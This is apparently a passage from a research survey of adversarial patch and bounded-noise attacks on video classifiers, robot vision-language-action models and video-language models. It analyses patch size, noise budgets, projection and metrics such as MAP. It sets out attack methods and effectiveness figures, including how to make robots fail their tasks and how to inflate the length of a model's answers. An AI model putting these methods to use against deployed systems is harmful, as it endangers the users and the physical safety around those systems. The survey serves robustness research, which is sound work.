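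Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were almost exactly proportional across the networks they trained on CIFAR-10. They take this as a sign that the gradient's values behave like uncorrelated numbers of similar size, but the norms would also be proportional if the gradient were equally uneven in every network. The result is also weak evidence about video classifiers such as I3D, in which some frames matter much more than others.

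The fooling rate also does not fall in proportion to the gain. A label flips when the loss rises past some threshold, and an attack on the whole input often has more gain than it needs. *Prior Convictions* (2018) tested a one-step attack under an ℓ∞ budget, using the correct sign for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest. On average this gives 20% of the full first-order gain, yet it fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. In a similar test, *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) used the correct signs for the 30% of values with the largest gradients, and three image classifiers misclassified about 70% of images. Both tests left random noise on the remaining pixels, which a patch would leave unchanged, so some of the errors may come from that noise.

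An experiment with an actual patch supports this. As a baseline for their own attack, Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested a patch that covered 14% of an image and could change each value by at most 16 out of 255. If the gradient is evenly spread, this affects the model's output as much as a change of 2.25 across the whole image. The attacker had full access to the models, and the patch made four classifiers label 70.5% to 98.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs "toaster". Even a targeted attack was therefore possible with only 14% of the gain that the same budget would give across the whole image, though 16 is a fairly generous limit.

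The linear approximation is least reliable for strong noise, so the figure of 100% for ℓ1 is the least reliable in the table. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients alone explained most of the vulnerability they measured, but they tested this with changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 out of 255. A change of 80 is more than 60 times larger. Over that distance the gradient can shrink, grow or reverse, so the true gain may be well above or below the estimate.

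Limits on pixel values also rule out the best perturbation under ℓ1, which in the worked example would change a single value by 2.4 million. Croce and Hein show that the attacker should instead rank the values by the size of their gradient and change each in turn as far as the limits allow, until the budget runs out. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 255, each can move 127.5 on average in the direction the attacker wants, so using the whole budget takes about 18,900 values, or 3.1% of the clip. A 5% patch is large enough for this, but a 1% patch can use only about 32% of the budget and, with an even gradient, keeps about 32% of the gain.

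### Keeping the noise within the budget

Most white-box attacks build up their noise over many small steps, and any step may push it over the limit. At each step, projected gradient descent, the standard method, changes the video slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then replaces the result with a nearby video that satisfies the constraints, a correction called projection.

For ℓ∞, projection works on each value separately:

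δᵢ ← min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ))

If the budget is 4 and a step brings the change to a pixel from +3 to +5, the attack cuts the change back to +4. It then clips the pixel's value to between 0 and 255, so a pixel that starts at 253 can rise by only 2. *FeatureFool* clips its full-frame noise in this order, but either order gives the same result because the two limits combine into a single permitted interval for each pixel. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that clipping twice gives the exact projection, meaning the closest permitted video.

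For ℓ2, the attack rescales the noise as a whole:

if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, then δ ← δ × ε / ‖δ‖₂

Rescaling keeps the pattern of the noise and lowers its strength everywhere. The attack must still clip the pixels to their valid range, which can leave part of the budget unused. For example, noise of +30 and +40 on two pixels has an ℓ2 length of 50, and rescaling it to a budget of 25 gives +15 and +20. If the first pixel started at 252, clipping reduces its change to +3, and the length falls to 20.2. The permitted noise closest to the original is +3 and +24.8, which uses the full 25. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* shows that rescaling and then clipping always gives a valid result for ℓ2, but not always the closest one.

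The same shortcut causes more problems under ℓ1, where budgets are large compared with the pixel range. Croce and Hein found that earlier ℓ1 attacks used it and so could not reach some perturbations the budget permits. Exact projection made those attacks stronger in almost all cases. By combining it with better steps, they showed that earlier work had overestimated how well models resist ℓ1 attacks.

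A patch attack also multiplies the noise by a mask, and under ℓ2 it should do this before rescaling, because the budget for an additive patch applies to the masked noise. If it rescales first, noise outside the patch uses up part of the budget before the mask removes it. When the noise is evenly spread, a 5% patch is then left with 22% of the permitted length, so each value in the worked example changes by 4 instead of 17.9. Under ℓ∞ the order does not matter. *LogoStyleFool* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also applies its budget to the masked noise, but measures that noise relative to a video that already has a logo pasted on it.

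An attack can also limit area and strength together. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a projection for still images that permits changes to at most k pixels and by at most ε each. It first clips every value to its permitted interval, then keeps only the k pixels whose changes bring the result closest to the unprojected image and restores the rest. The chosen pixels can lie anywhere, so they form scattered dots rather than a patch, but the two limits together rule out both unlimited changes to a few pixels and small changes to the whole image.

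### Why whole-video averages flatter small patches

Since MAP also counts the values that the attack never touched, confining the noise to a patch lowers it in proportion to the area:

MAP over the whole video = a × mean change inside the patch

A patch covering 5% of the pixels therefore has a MAP 20 times lower than the average change inside it. If such a patch changes its pixels by 60 on average, its MAP is 3, which is lower than the MAP of 4 for barely visible noise that changes the whole clip by 4. In the worked example, the first and last rows both have a MAP of 4, although the change is 4 in the first row and 80 in the last.

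If the gradient has uniform magnitude γ and the noise matches its signs, the first-order gain is γ times the ℓ1 norm. MAP is the ℓ1 norm divided by N, so in this case it is proportional to the gain and gives no separate information about how visible the noise is. An attack that succeeds with a very low MAP may have found a place where the model is unusually sensitive, and the noise there may still be strong.

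In the AstFocus tests by Wei and colleagues, MAP fell from 6.37 to 3.35, but the noise may not have become fainter where it appears. The attack's squares appear in ten of a clip's 16 frames and cover about 21% of the clip. If they had stayed in place, the mean change inside them would have been about 16, more than double the unrestricted attack's 6.37. Because the squares move, the true figure is lower, somewhere between 3.35 and about 16.

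An attack's design can also keep its MAP low. If noise may change a fraction a of the values by at most ε each, MAP can't exceed aε. Wei and colleagues say that an earlier black-box attack has a lower MAP than AstFocus because it puts noise only on fixed key frames and clips it to a small range. Against C3D on UCF-101, that attack had a MAP of 3.0 and fooled the model on 42% of videos, while AstFocus had a MAP of 4.0 and fooled it on 90%. Unlike the AstFocus paper, some earlier papers also averaged MAP over successful attacks only.

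Similarity scores have the same weakness when they average over the whole image. Dutta and Zhang computed SSIM, a structural similarity measure where 1 means identical, for whole images and the patch alone. On the ResNet-50 classifier, a replacement patch over 14% of the image scored 0.01 inside the patch and 0.82 overall. The bounded patch, with its limit of 16 out of 255, scored 0.79 inside and 0.95 overall. Despite that high overall score, 28 viewers who compared clean and altered images picked out the bounded patch 94.5% of the time.

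Image-quality researchers met this problem with ordinary distortions. Ziaei Nafchi, Shahkolaei and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Deviation Similarity Index*, observe that people penalise severely damaged areas heavily, while averaging in clean areas can cancel out the damage. They score images by how much the quality varies from place to place. *A Comparative Study of Quality and Content-Based Spatial Pooling Strategies* (2018) describes the mean as the most common choice for pooling local quality scores. It also describes an alternative, percentile methods, which give extra weight to the worst parts of an image. One tuned version gives extra weight to the worst 6%, which could include all of a 5% patch.

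Three figures would remove most of the ambiguity about a patch attack: the occluded area a, the largest change anywhere, and the mean change m inside the patch. The area shows how much of the video the attacker altered, the largest change reveals a few extreme pixels that the mean would hide, and the mean shows the usual strength of the noise. Readers can also use these figures to calculate MAP (am) and ℓ1 (aNm), and to bound ℓ2 between m√(aN) and √(aN × m × largest change). For a 5% patch in the example clip with a mean change of 10 and a largest change of 16, ℓ2 lies between about 1,735 and 2,195. For video, papers should also report the number of altered frames, since the same 5% can be a small square throughout the clip or a large one that appears briefly.

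## How does attack success change with patch size?

Researchers either fix the patch size and count how many attacks succeed, or require every attack to succeed and search for the smallest patch that works. In principle the two methods give the same information, because the fooling rate at a given size is the share of videos whose smallest working patch is no larger than that size. The most detailed evidence on video classifiers dates from 2023 and comes from searches for the smallest patch. Curves of success rate against patch size come mainly from image classifiers and, since 2025, from models that control robots.

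### The smallest patch that works

In STDE, the 2023 hard-label attack by Jiang and colleagues, the attacker can't tell whether a failed patch nearly worked. The search therefore starts from patches that already fool the model and shrinks them as long as they still do.

The attack cuts rectangular patches from a second video, called the target video, which has a different label, so it doesn't need to search over colours. It searches only over two opposite corners of one rectangle per frame and a list of the frames that receive a patch, which is 80 numbers for a 16-frame clip.

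The search is evolutionary, meaning that it keeps a set of candidates, combines them and discards the worst. STDE holds 15 candidates, all of which fool the model, and repeats these steps:

1. It takes the best candidate and two others at random.
2. It moves the best candidate's corners by the difference between the other two. If the left edge of a rectangle is at pixel 30 in the best candidate and at 42 and 38 in the others, the new edge is at 34.
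3. It keeps a patch in a frame only if the best candidate has one there and at least one of the other two does as well, so the number of patched frames tends to fall.
4. It shifts the corners at random by up to one pixel and switches one or two frames on or off, which helps the search to escape dead ends.
5. It queries the model once. If the new candidate fools the model and scores better than the worst of the 15, it takes that candidate's place.

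The score is the number of pixels under the patches (the ℓ0 norm here) minus a bonus for patches that overlap from frame to frame. Jiang and colleagues argue that overlapping patches preserve more of what happens in the target video.

STDE succeeded on every test video, which is unsurprising given its design. A patch that covered the whole clip would turn it into the target video, which the model already labels as the attacker wants. Since some patch size always works, the occluded area is more informative than the success rate. The table gives the average occluded area for three classifiers: C3D, Non-local (which relates distant parts of a clip to one another) and TPN (which processes a clip at several speeds).

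| Classifier | Dataset | Untargeted: area | Targeted: area |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | UCF-101 | 4.06% | 18.70% |
| Non-local | UCF-101 | 0.70% | 9.33% |
| TPN | UCF-101 | 3.64% | 9.41% |
| C3D | Kinetics-400 | 2.06% | 26.10% |
| Non-local | Kinetics-400 | 1.03% | 7.02% |
| TPN | Kinetics-400 | 6.14% | 20.00% |

On average, the patches covered about 3% of the video in untargeted attacks and 15% in targeted ones. The area needed also depended heavily on the model. An area of 0.7% is equivalent to a square in every frame with sides about a twelfth of the frame's height, and TPN on Kinetics-400 needed nearly nine times that area.

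These areas are upper limits, since a better search might find smaller patches. When Jiang and colleagues removed the search over frames, the average area rose from 15.1% to 20.8% in targeted attacks and from 2.9% to 3.3% in untargeted ones. Removing the random changes in step 4 added about 20% to the area in targeted attacks on C3D, and filling the rectangles with random noise or a single colour added about 5% in untargeted attacks. (The paper appears to mean percentage points.)

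They also compared minimising ℓ0 with minimising ℓ2. Using ℓ0 reduced the patch area by 1% in targeted attacks and by 0.16% in untargeted ones, again apparently in percentage points. ℓ2 also counts how much each pixel changes, so minimising it tends to place the patch where the two videos already look alike, even if the patch has to be larger. They measured only area, which is what ℓ0 minimises, so the results don't show whether the ℓ2 patches were fainter.

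Attack success depends on more than patch area. Jiang and colleagues ran several older attacks with similar areas, giving them only the model's top label. In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, Patch-Rs and TPA both covered 25% of the video, but Patch-Rs succeeded on 4% of clips and TPA on 82%. Patch-Rs looks for patterns by random search, while Jiang and colleagues filled TPA's patches with pieces of the target video. The two attacks also search differently, so the contents of the patch may not explain the whole gap.

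### Do smaller patches take more queries?

A smaller patch gives each query less to work with. The logo attack by Cao and colleagues adds noise to a logo in many small steps, and each step adds a faint wave pattern cropped to the logo. If η is the size of a step, *a* the logo's share of the frame and K the number of steps, they give an upper bound for the noise:

‖M ⊙ δ‖₂ ≤ η√(aK)

By this formula, halving the logo's area doubles the number of steps needed to allow the same total change. Most steps need at least one query, so an attack with a smaller logo should take more queries.

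A test by Cao and colleagues supports this. Their attack normally penalises large logos. When they dropped the penalty in untargeted attacks on C3D, the average logo grew from about 5.8% to 7.1% of the frame, and the attack needed considerably fewer queries. The fooling rate was already close to 100%, so it had little room to rise.

The 2025 attack by Ramesh Babu and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Labs allows a more direct comparison of patch sizes. Its temporal agent picks the frames, and its spatial agent picks a region in two stages. The spatial agent first divides the frame into a coarse grid and chooses one cell, with a reward for cells containing object outlines. It then divides that cell into a finer grid and chooses one small square, with a reward for movement. With eight cells at each stage, the agent would choose twice from eight options instead of once from 64.

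The attack repeatedly adds noise of a fixed strength to the chosen squares until the label changes. It then removes noise from the squares, starting with those that matter least, wherever the label stays wrong without it. Because the strength is fixed, the attack can reduce MAP only by covering less of the video.

Ramesh Babu and colleagues compared squares of 13 by 13 pixels with squares of 5 by 5.

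| Dataset | Classifier | MAP, 13 × 13 | MAP, 5 × 5 | Queries, 13 × 13 | Queries, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 | C3D | 1.22 | 0.39 | 3,136 | 851 |
| HMDB-51 | SlowFast | 1.48 | 0.22 | 555 | 2,361 |
| HMDB-51 | TSM | 1.32 | 0.34 | 774 | 1,619 |
| HMDB-51 | TSN | 1.67 | 0.35 | 3,206 | 1,956 |
| UCF-101 | C3D | 4.75 | 1.00 | 2,404 | 1,757 |
| UCF-101 | SlowFast | 1.58 | 0.17 | 735 | 397 |
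| UCF-101 | TSM | 1.56 | 0.32 | 677 | 3,858 |
| UCF-101 | TSN | 1.48 | 0.26 | 1,500 | 1,947 |

MAP fell in all eight comparisons. The number of queries rose in four comparisons and fell in the other four, including a drop of almost three quarters for C3D on HMDB-51. These figures don't establish a general trade-off, although the paper states that smaller patches need more queries.

The area an attack covers depends on the number of patches as well as their size. Shrinking the squares from 13-by-13 to 5-by-5 pixels cut the area of each by a factor of 6.8, while MAP fell by a factor of between 3.1 and 9.3. If the noise was equally strong in both tests and the squares did not overlap, the attack left more of the small squares than the large ones in place in six of the eight comparisons, and about twice as many for C3D on HMDB-51. On the same assumptions, the total area still shrank every time,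 perhaps because small squares can cover a sensitive spot without adding unnecessary noise around it.

The comparison doesn't include success rates, which limits what we can conclude from it about patch size. In the paper's main results, the attack succeeded on 78% to 100% of videos, depending on the model, the dataset and the type of noise. If the smaller squares failed on the hardest videos and the averages left those videos out, the MAP and query counts for those squares would look better than they should.

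The main results also probably contain a copying error. On HMDB-51, the MAP values for blur, dead pixels and Gaussian noise are 0.835, 1.824 and 1.016 for both TSM and C3D, although the query counts and success rates differ. The C3D values are more doubtful, because on UCF-101 the attack's MAP was two to four times higher for C3D than for TSM.

### Size curves from robot models

Recent work on robots includes the full curves of attack success against patch size that these video studies lack. It tests vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and output the robot's next movement. Unlike video classifiers, these models choose a series of movements, each from a new image. An attack succeeds if the robot fails to complete its task, though the robot sometimes fails even without a patch. The patch usually stays in view throughout the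 task. The tests below all use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and replacement patches unless stated otherwise.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) present DURA, which uses an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary objects. To test size, they gave the attacker full access to the OpenVLA model and ran the attack three times at each size. Without a patch, the robot failed 15% of its attempts. Patches covering up to 1% of the image had a modest effect. At 2% the robot failed 77% of its attempts, at 5% it failed 99%, and with larger patches it failed every time. An ordinary picture the same size as the patch in the main experiments raised the failure rate only to 27%, so neither chance nor blocking the view explains the jump.

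Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested their attack, EDPA, on three models with patches covering 2%, 4%, 8% and 10% of the image. All three models failed more often as the patch grew. EDPA needs access only to the parts of the model that encode its inputs, and it makes a patch that changes the encoded image as much as possible. The main experiments used a patch of 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, or 5%. At that size, OpenVLA failed every attempt, its successor OpenVLA-OFT failed 65% and π0 failed 46%. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and the attack put a separate patch in each view.

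Attack success rises more gradually with patch size when the attacker has no access to the target model. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed patches on OpenVLA and used them against OpenVLA-OFT. The robot completed 79.75% of its tasks with a 3% patch, 61.50% at 5%, 39.00% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, found the steepest change. They attacked FastWAM, a world action model, which learns to predict both how a scene will change and how the robot should move. Enlarging the patch from 3.35% to 3.96% of the input cut task success from 65.60% to 3.85%. With random patches of the same two sizes, task success fell only from 90.80% to 89.25%. The input was 224 by 448 pixels, so the patch grew from about 58 to 63 pixels a side.

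Those percentages are not directly comparable with the others because FastWAM's input combines two camera views and the patch appears in only one. The patch grew from about 6.7% to 7.9% of the view that contains it, which is the measure used throughout the table.

| Study | Model attacked | Attacker's access | Patch, share of its view | Attempts failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | OpenVLA | Full | 2% | 77% |
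| | | | 5% | 99% |
| Xu, Koh and colleagues | OpenVLA | Encoders only | 5% | 100% |
| | OpenVLA-OFT | Encoders only | 5% | 65% |
| | π0 | Encoders only | 5% | 46% |
| Lu, Yu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | None | 3% | 20% |
| | | | 5% | 39% |
| | | | 7% | 61% |
| | | | 10% | 79% |
| Lu, Jiang and colleagues | FastWAM | Visual encoder only | 6.7% | 34% |
| | | | 7.9% | 96% |

At a patch size of 5%, the failure rate ranged from 39% to 100%, depending on the model and how much access the attacker had. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 65% of attempts when the attacker could use its encoders and in 39% when the patch came from another model, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

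Attack success also depends on the patch's position. When Lu, Jiang and colleagues moved a finished patch from the upper-left corner of the view to the other corners, the robot completed 93.5% to 95% of its tasks, about as many as with random patches. When they optimised a new patch of the same size for each corner, the robot completed none. A patch that is large enough to work in the position it was made for can therefore fail elsewhere, although Lu, Yu and colleagues trained their patches at random positions to avoid this weakness.

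If the attacker knows which parts of the image matter, perturbing a larger area may add almost nothing to attack success. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2025) attacked OpenVLA with additive noise, comparing noise over the whole image with noise confined to the 10% of image blocks that the model's visual encoder attended to most. When each pixel value could change by at most 4 out of 255, the average failure rate was 90.7% for the whole image and 91.4% for the selected blocks. At a limit of 2, both versions caused failures in about 39% of attempts, and at 8 they did so in every attempt. If the gradient had been spread evenly over the image, the confined noise would have had only a tenth of the first-order gain of the whole-image noise, so the model's sensitivity was probably concentrated in those blocks.

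### A gradual rise or a threshold?

Han and colleagues describe their curve as a threshold, and the jump for FastWAM looks like one too. The results of Lu, Yu and colleagues include several steep drops, although their average looks gradual. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in each of LIBERO's four task groups.

| Patch size | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
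| 3% | 79% | 86% | 88% | 66% |
| 5% | 69% | 74% | 76% | 27% |
| 7% | 28% | 78% | 35% | 15% |
| 10% | 41% | 6% | 35% | 1% |

Success on the long tasks fell most between patch sizes of 3% and 5%, on the spatial and goal tasks between 5% and 7%, and on the object tasks between 7% and 10%. The average across tasks has a smooth slope because these drops occur at different sizes.

Each video likewise has some smallest patch that fools the model. If these smallest patches are all about the same size, the fooling rate jumps at that size, and if they vary widely, it climbs slowly. STDE finds a working patch area for each video, so the paper could have plotted fooling rate against patch size for three classifiers, but it reports only average areas. An average of 3% could mean that nearly every video needs about 3%, or that most need under 1% and a few need 20%.

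Robot tasks may also have sharper thresholds than video classification because a robot has to make many good decisions in a row. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions and a patch spoils each one independently. If the chance of spoiling each decision is 1%, the robot completes 82% of its tasks. At 10%, it completes 12%. A modest increase in the patch's effect on each decision can therefore sharply reduce task success. A video classifier usually gives one label per clip, so its errors do not compound in this way.

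Lu, Jiang and colleagues partly explain how a small patch can disable a whole system. FastWAM's visual encoder has an attention layer, which lets each part of the image draw on information from the others. Measured by squared magnitude, less than 1% of the change caused by their patch lay outside the patch's own area before this layer, and 71% did after it. With a random patch of the same size, more than 99% of the change stayed within the patch's area. The patches in this test covered 6.5% of the input, so the results show how the damage spreads but not why the attack becomes effective near 4%.

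Results close to a threshold are also less reliable. In the DURA tests, the three runs differed most when the patch covered 2% to 3% of the image, and agreed at sizes where every attempt failed. A curve based on one patch per size could slightly misplace the jump in success.

A larger patch does not always work better in practice, although a perfect search would never do worse with more room. Attackers usually optimise a new patch for each size, and the larger one can turn out worse. In the tests by Lu, Yu and colleagues, success on the spatial tasks recovered from 28% to 41% when the patch grew from 7% to 10%. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a study of models that combine images and language, likewise found that attack success generally rose with patch scale but not at every step. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), however, success against an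 image classifier rose at every step from 8-by-8 to 128-by-128 pixels, and was close to 100% from 64 by 64 upwards.

There is too little evidence on video classifiers to tell whether attack success rises gradually with patch size or jumps at a threshold. The AstFocus tuning tests can't show which, because the squares moved during the attack and their size did not determine the total area they covered.

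### Why targeted attacks need more area

The smallest patch that produces one chosen label can't be smaller than the smallest patch that produces any wrong label. This explains why STDE's patches were larger when the attack had to produce a chosen label, but not how much larger. The ratio ranged from 2.6 for TPN to 13 for Non-local, both on UCF-101.

Part of the explanation is that an untargeted patch can succeed by hiding evidence for the correct class, while a targeted patch has to add evidence for a specific wrong one. Covering a bowling ball may be enough to stop a model from classifying a video as "bowling", but it doesn't make "billiards" a particularly likely result. Jiang and colleagues found that random noise and single-colour blocks worked in untargeted attacks, though they needed more area. In targeted attacks, neither could produce the successful starting patches that STDE requires.

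C3D's results fit this account. It labelled 86.3% of UCF-101 videos correctly but only 54.3% of Kinetics-400 videos. STDE needed about half as much patch area on Kinetics-400 as on UCF-101 to make C3D mislabel a video, but 40% more to make it output a chosen label. When a classifier is unsure of the right label, it is easy to make it output a wrong one, but making it output one specific label out of 400 can still be hard.

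STDE also fills its patches with ordinary footage instead of pixels optimised to mislead. In a targeted attack, it has to show enough of the target video for the model to recognise the action there. If a quarter of a surfing clip shows people playing billiards, "billiards" could be a reasonable answer. STDE covers 18.7% of the video in targeted attacks on C3D, and Cao and colleagues object that this hides much of the original content.

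The area also depends on the footage. When Jiang and colleagues took their target videos from YouTube instead of UCF-101, the area for targeted attacks fell from 9.3% to 5.3% for Non-local and from 9.4% to 6.8% for TPN, but stayed near 19% for C3D. They conclude that the source has little effect, which fits the untargeted results better than the targeted ones.

Targeted attacks can succeed with patches smaller than the 15% average. Cao and colleagues obtained the chosen label on 31% to 58% of UCF-101 videos with logos covering about 5% of the frame. Their attacker had more information than STDE's because it saw the top label's score. Even so, their targeted attacks often failed and took about 23,000 to 33,000 queries on average, compared with about 2,700 to 2,850 for STDE on the same dataset. With logos covering about 6% of the frame, their untargeted attacks succeeded on 92% to 98% of videos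 and took 2,300 to 3,700 queries.

Most of the attack's targeted successes came from its last stage, which changes the logo's pixels after its design, size and position have been chosen. Before that stage, the attack produced the chosen label on only 5% to 9% of videos, although it already caused some wrong label on 79% to 85%. The last stage doesn't change the logo's area, so the additional targeted successes weren't due to a larger patch.

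## How strong must the noise inside the patch be?

An attacker who computes new noise for every input can keep it very weak. A limit of 4 out of 255 was enough in the ADVLA tests on robots. A single patch for every input needs stronger noise, and a printed patch must also still work after it is printed and filmed. These differences explain much of why bounded noise had no effect in the VidDoS tests but worked about as well as an unbounded patch in the ADVLA tests.

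### Where bounded noise failed

Tang and colleagues designed VidDoS for questions that need only a short answer, such as whether a driver should take over the car. The attacker has full access to the model, trains one patch on a collection of videos, and then pastes it into the same place in every frame of other videos. The patch usually goes in the bottom right corner, where it doesn't hide the traffic.

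Tang and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time to see which parts mattered. The table gives the average length of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers on driving videos. Without an attack, the average was 2.0 tokens, and no answer could be longer than 512 tokens.

| Version of the attack | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard: replacement patch, 96 × 96 pixels, fixed position, 16 sampled frames | 172.6 |
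| 48 × 48 pixels | 94.5 |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 307.8 |
| Random position | 104.2 |
| 8 sampled frames | 371.4 |
| Additive noise with an ℓ∞ limit | 2.0 |

The strength of the noise mattered much more than the size of the patch. A patch with a quarter of the standard area still produced answers more than half as long as those from the standard patch, but limiting the change to each pixel value eliminated the effect. Tang and colleagues conclude that language models are highly robust to small pixel changes and that the attacker has to replace the pixels.

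One test can't support such a broad conclusion. The paper doesn't give the limit for the additive noise, which could have been 4/255 or 32/255. It is also unclear how much of the frame the noise covered, because the paper calls it a patch here but elsewhere describes the additive variant as covering the full frame.

Bounded attacks can also fail because of poor tuning. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (Kinfu and Vidal, 2022) added bounded noise to whole UCF-101 videos and found that only a narrow range of step sizes gave the strongest attack. The best step was about 1 for a budget of 4 and about 1.8 for a budget of 8, and steps that were too small made the attack very weak. The classifier's accuracy fell from 92.3% to about 2% under attack, so the noise was strong enough to fool it.

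Halving the number of sampled frames from 16 to 8 doubled the length of the answers. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the patch when it sees fewer frames. This result is also uncertain, because answer lengths under VidDoS varied at least as much between tests that apparently used the same model and dataset. VidDoS produced 172.6 tokens in this series of tests, 394.6 in the main comparison and about 487 in a test of random sampling. The difference between additive noise and replacement is far larger than this variation.

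Later work shows that very small pixel changes can control what a model in the same family reports. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) introduced TokRA, which adds noise to a source video until the model's internal representation of each part of the picture resembles that of the same part of a target video. With the noise limited to 1 out of 255, Qwen3-VL confirmed that the target object was present in 70.3% of the videos. In 35.9%, it also named the target as the main object and denied that the source object was there.

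TokRA shows that small pixel changes can reach the language model and alter its answers. It doesn't show that a faint patch would work, because its noise covers whole frames and the attacker computes that noise separately for each video with full access to the model.

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar also tested an attack that trains the noise to make the model write a chosen text, which is closer to the VidDoS approach. On still images, its success rate stayed at about 24% as the budget rose from 4 to 16, while TokRA's rose from 38.2% to 72%. A larger budget therefore did little to help an attack with a poor training objective. The objective can't fully explain the VidDoS result, though, because the replacement patch worked with a similar one.

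### Where bounded noise worked

ADVLA, the attack by Zhang, Tao and colleagues on the robot model OpenVLA, needs less access than VidDoS. The attacker can compute gradients through the visual encoder and the layer that passes its output to the language model, but not through the language model or the part that chooses the robot's movements. The attack computes new noise for every camera frame to push the encoder's output away from its normal value.

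The sparse version follows the encoder's attention, which falls mostly on the robot arm, and optimises the noise in about 26 of the image's 256 blocks. These blocks don't have to touch. The table gives the average failure rate across the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Limit, out of 255 | Optimisation steps | Attempts failed |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 23.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 39.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 91.4% |
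| 4 | 5 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 6 | 100% |
| 8 | 8 | 100% |

The robot sometimes failed even without an attack. Noise limited to 2 spoiled only about a fifth of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, while noise limited to 4 spoiled about 89% of them after four steps. Random noise of the same strengths left the failure rate at 24% to 25%, so the pattern of the noise was essential.

The sweep doesn't isolate the effect of noise strength, because the number of steps rose with the limit. The published update rule clips each step to the limit but not the running total, so six steps of 1 could change a pixel by 6. The extra steps at a limit of 4 may therefore have made the noise stronger, so the four-step result is the safer estimate for that limit. The published procedure also starts with faint random noise over the whole image, so the other 90% of the blocks may not have been completely clean.

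Zhang, Tao and colleagues compared ADVLA with UADA, which trains a replacement patch with no limit on its strength. On the same tasks, both attacks made the robot fail every attempt, although ADVLA needed six steps to do so. Replacing the pixels therefore made the attack no more successful. UADA took about 15 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train a patch for one group of tasks, and the attacker can then reuse that patch. ADVLA takes about 0.06 seconds per step, but the attacker has to compute new noise for each frame and insert it between the camera and the model.

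The choice of blocks probably helped ADVLA succeed with such faint noise. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that success under an ℓ∞ limit depends heavily on which regions the attack changes. ADVLA follows the model's attention from frame to frame, whereas VidDoS puts its patch in a corner to keep it away from the main objects.

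### Why a shared patch needs more strength

An important difference between ADVLA, which succeeded, and the bounded version of VidDoS, which failed, is that ADVLA's noise has to work on only one frame, while the VidDoS patch has to work on many videos. The attacker's access doesn't explain the different results, because the VidDoS attacker had more access.

The first-order estimate used earlier for ℓp budgets shows why this matters. Noise made for one video can follow the sign of that video's gradient at every value, but shared noise can move each value in only one direction, which will be wrong for some of the videos. If the signs for n videos are independent, the best the attacker can do is follow the majority at each value. The average gain per video is then a fraction of what separate noise would achieve:

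fraction of the gain kept ≈ √(2 / πn)

For 100 videos, this is 8%. To make up the difference, the shared noise would have to be about 12.5 times as strong, with changes of 50 out of 255 instead of 4. Real videos have much in common, so the increase needed in practice should be smaller.

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* also reports that, on still images, patches shared by all images did much worse than patches made for one image with the same budget. This was because the sensitive regions were in different places in different images.

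Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, measured how strong a shared patch has to be. They trained a single patch of 32 by 32 pixels to cover part of the gripper, taking up about 2% of the view from a robot's wrist camera. With no limit on its strength, the patch spoiled 99.8% of the tasks that the π0 model could otherwise complete. They then limited how far each pixel value could move from the plain grey patch they started with. With limits up to 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale (about 13 out of 255), the attack spoiled at most 8.2% of tasks. With a limit of 0.1 (about 26 out of 255), it spoiled 97%.

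This budget limits only the contrast within the patch. Even a plain grey patch changes the scene by hiding the gripper, so the result does not test an additive patch. It does suggest that a small shared patch can work with much less than full contrast, although it needs several times the strength that ADVLA used.

A greyscale patch needed about twice the budget of a coloured one, and the first-order estimate gives the same factor under simple assumptions. The red, green and blue values of a greyscale pixel have to change together. If their gradients are equal in size and have independent signs, changing them together achieves, on average, half the gain of changing each in its best direction.

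High contrast alone doesn't make a patch effective. Tae and Lee also tried UADA on π0, with a patch of the same size and no strength limit, and it spoiled only 13.2% of tasks. A patch with four times the area from EDPA, the attack on encoders described earlier, spoiled only 25.3%. UADA tries to change the final movement, and EDPA tries to change the encoded image. DRIFT instead targets the first of the ten steps in which π0 turns random numbers into a movement, and the error carries through the later steps.

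The attacker's goal probably also affects how strong the noise must be. ADVLA succeeds if it disrupts the robot's movements in any way that makes the task fail. VidDoS has to keep a model writing for hundreds of tokens after a question that calls for a one-word answer.

In *ChronoPatch*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tried to lengthen answers, but made separate patches for each still image. Their attacker sees only the finished reply. The attack first covers 5% of the image with replacement patches, then moves the pixels back towards their original values for as long as the reply stays above a chosen length.

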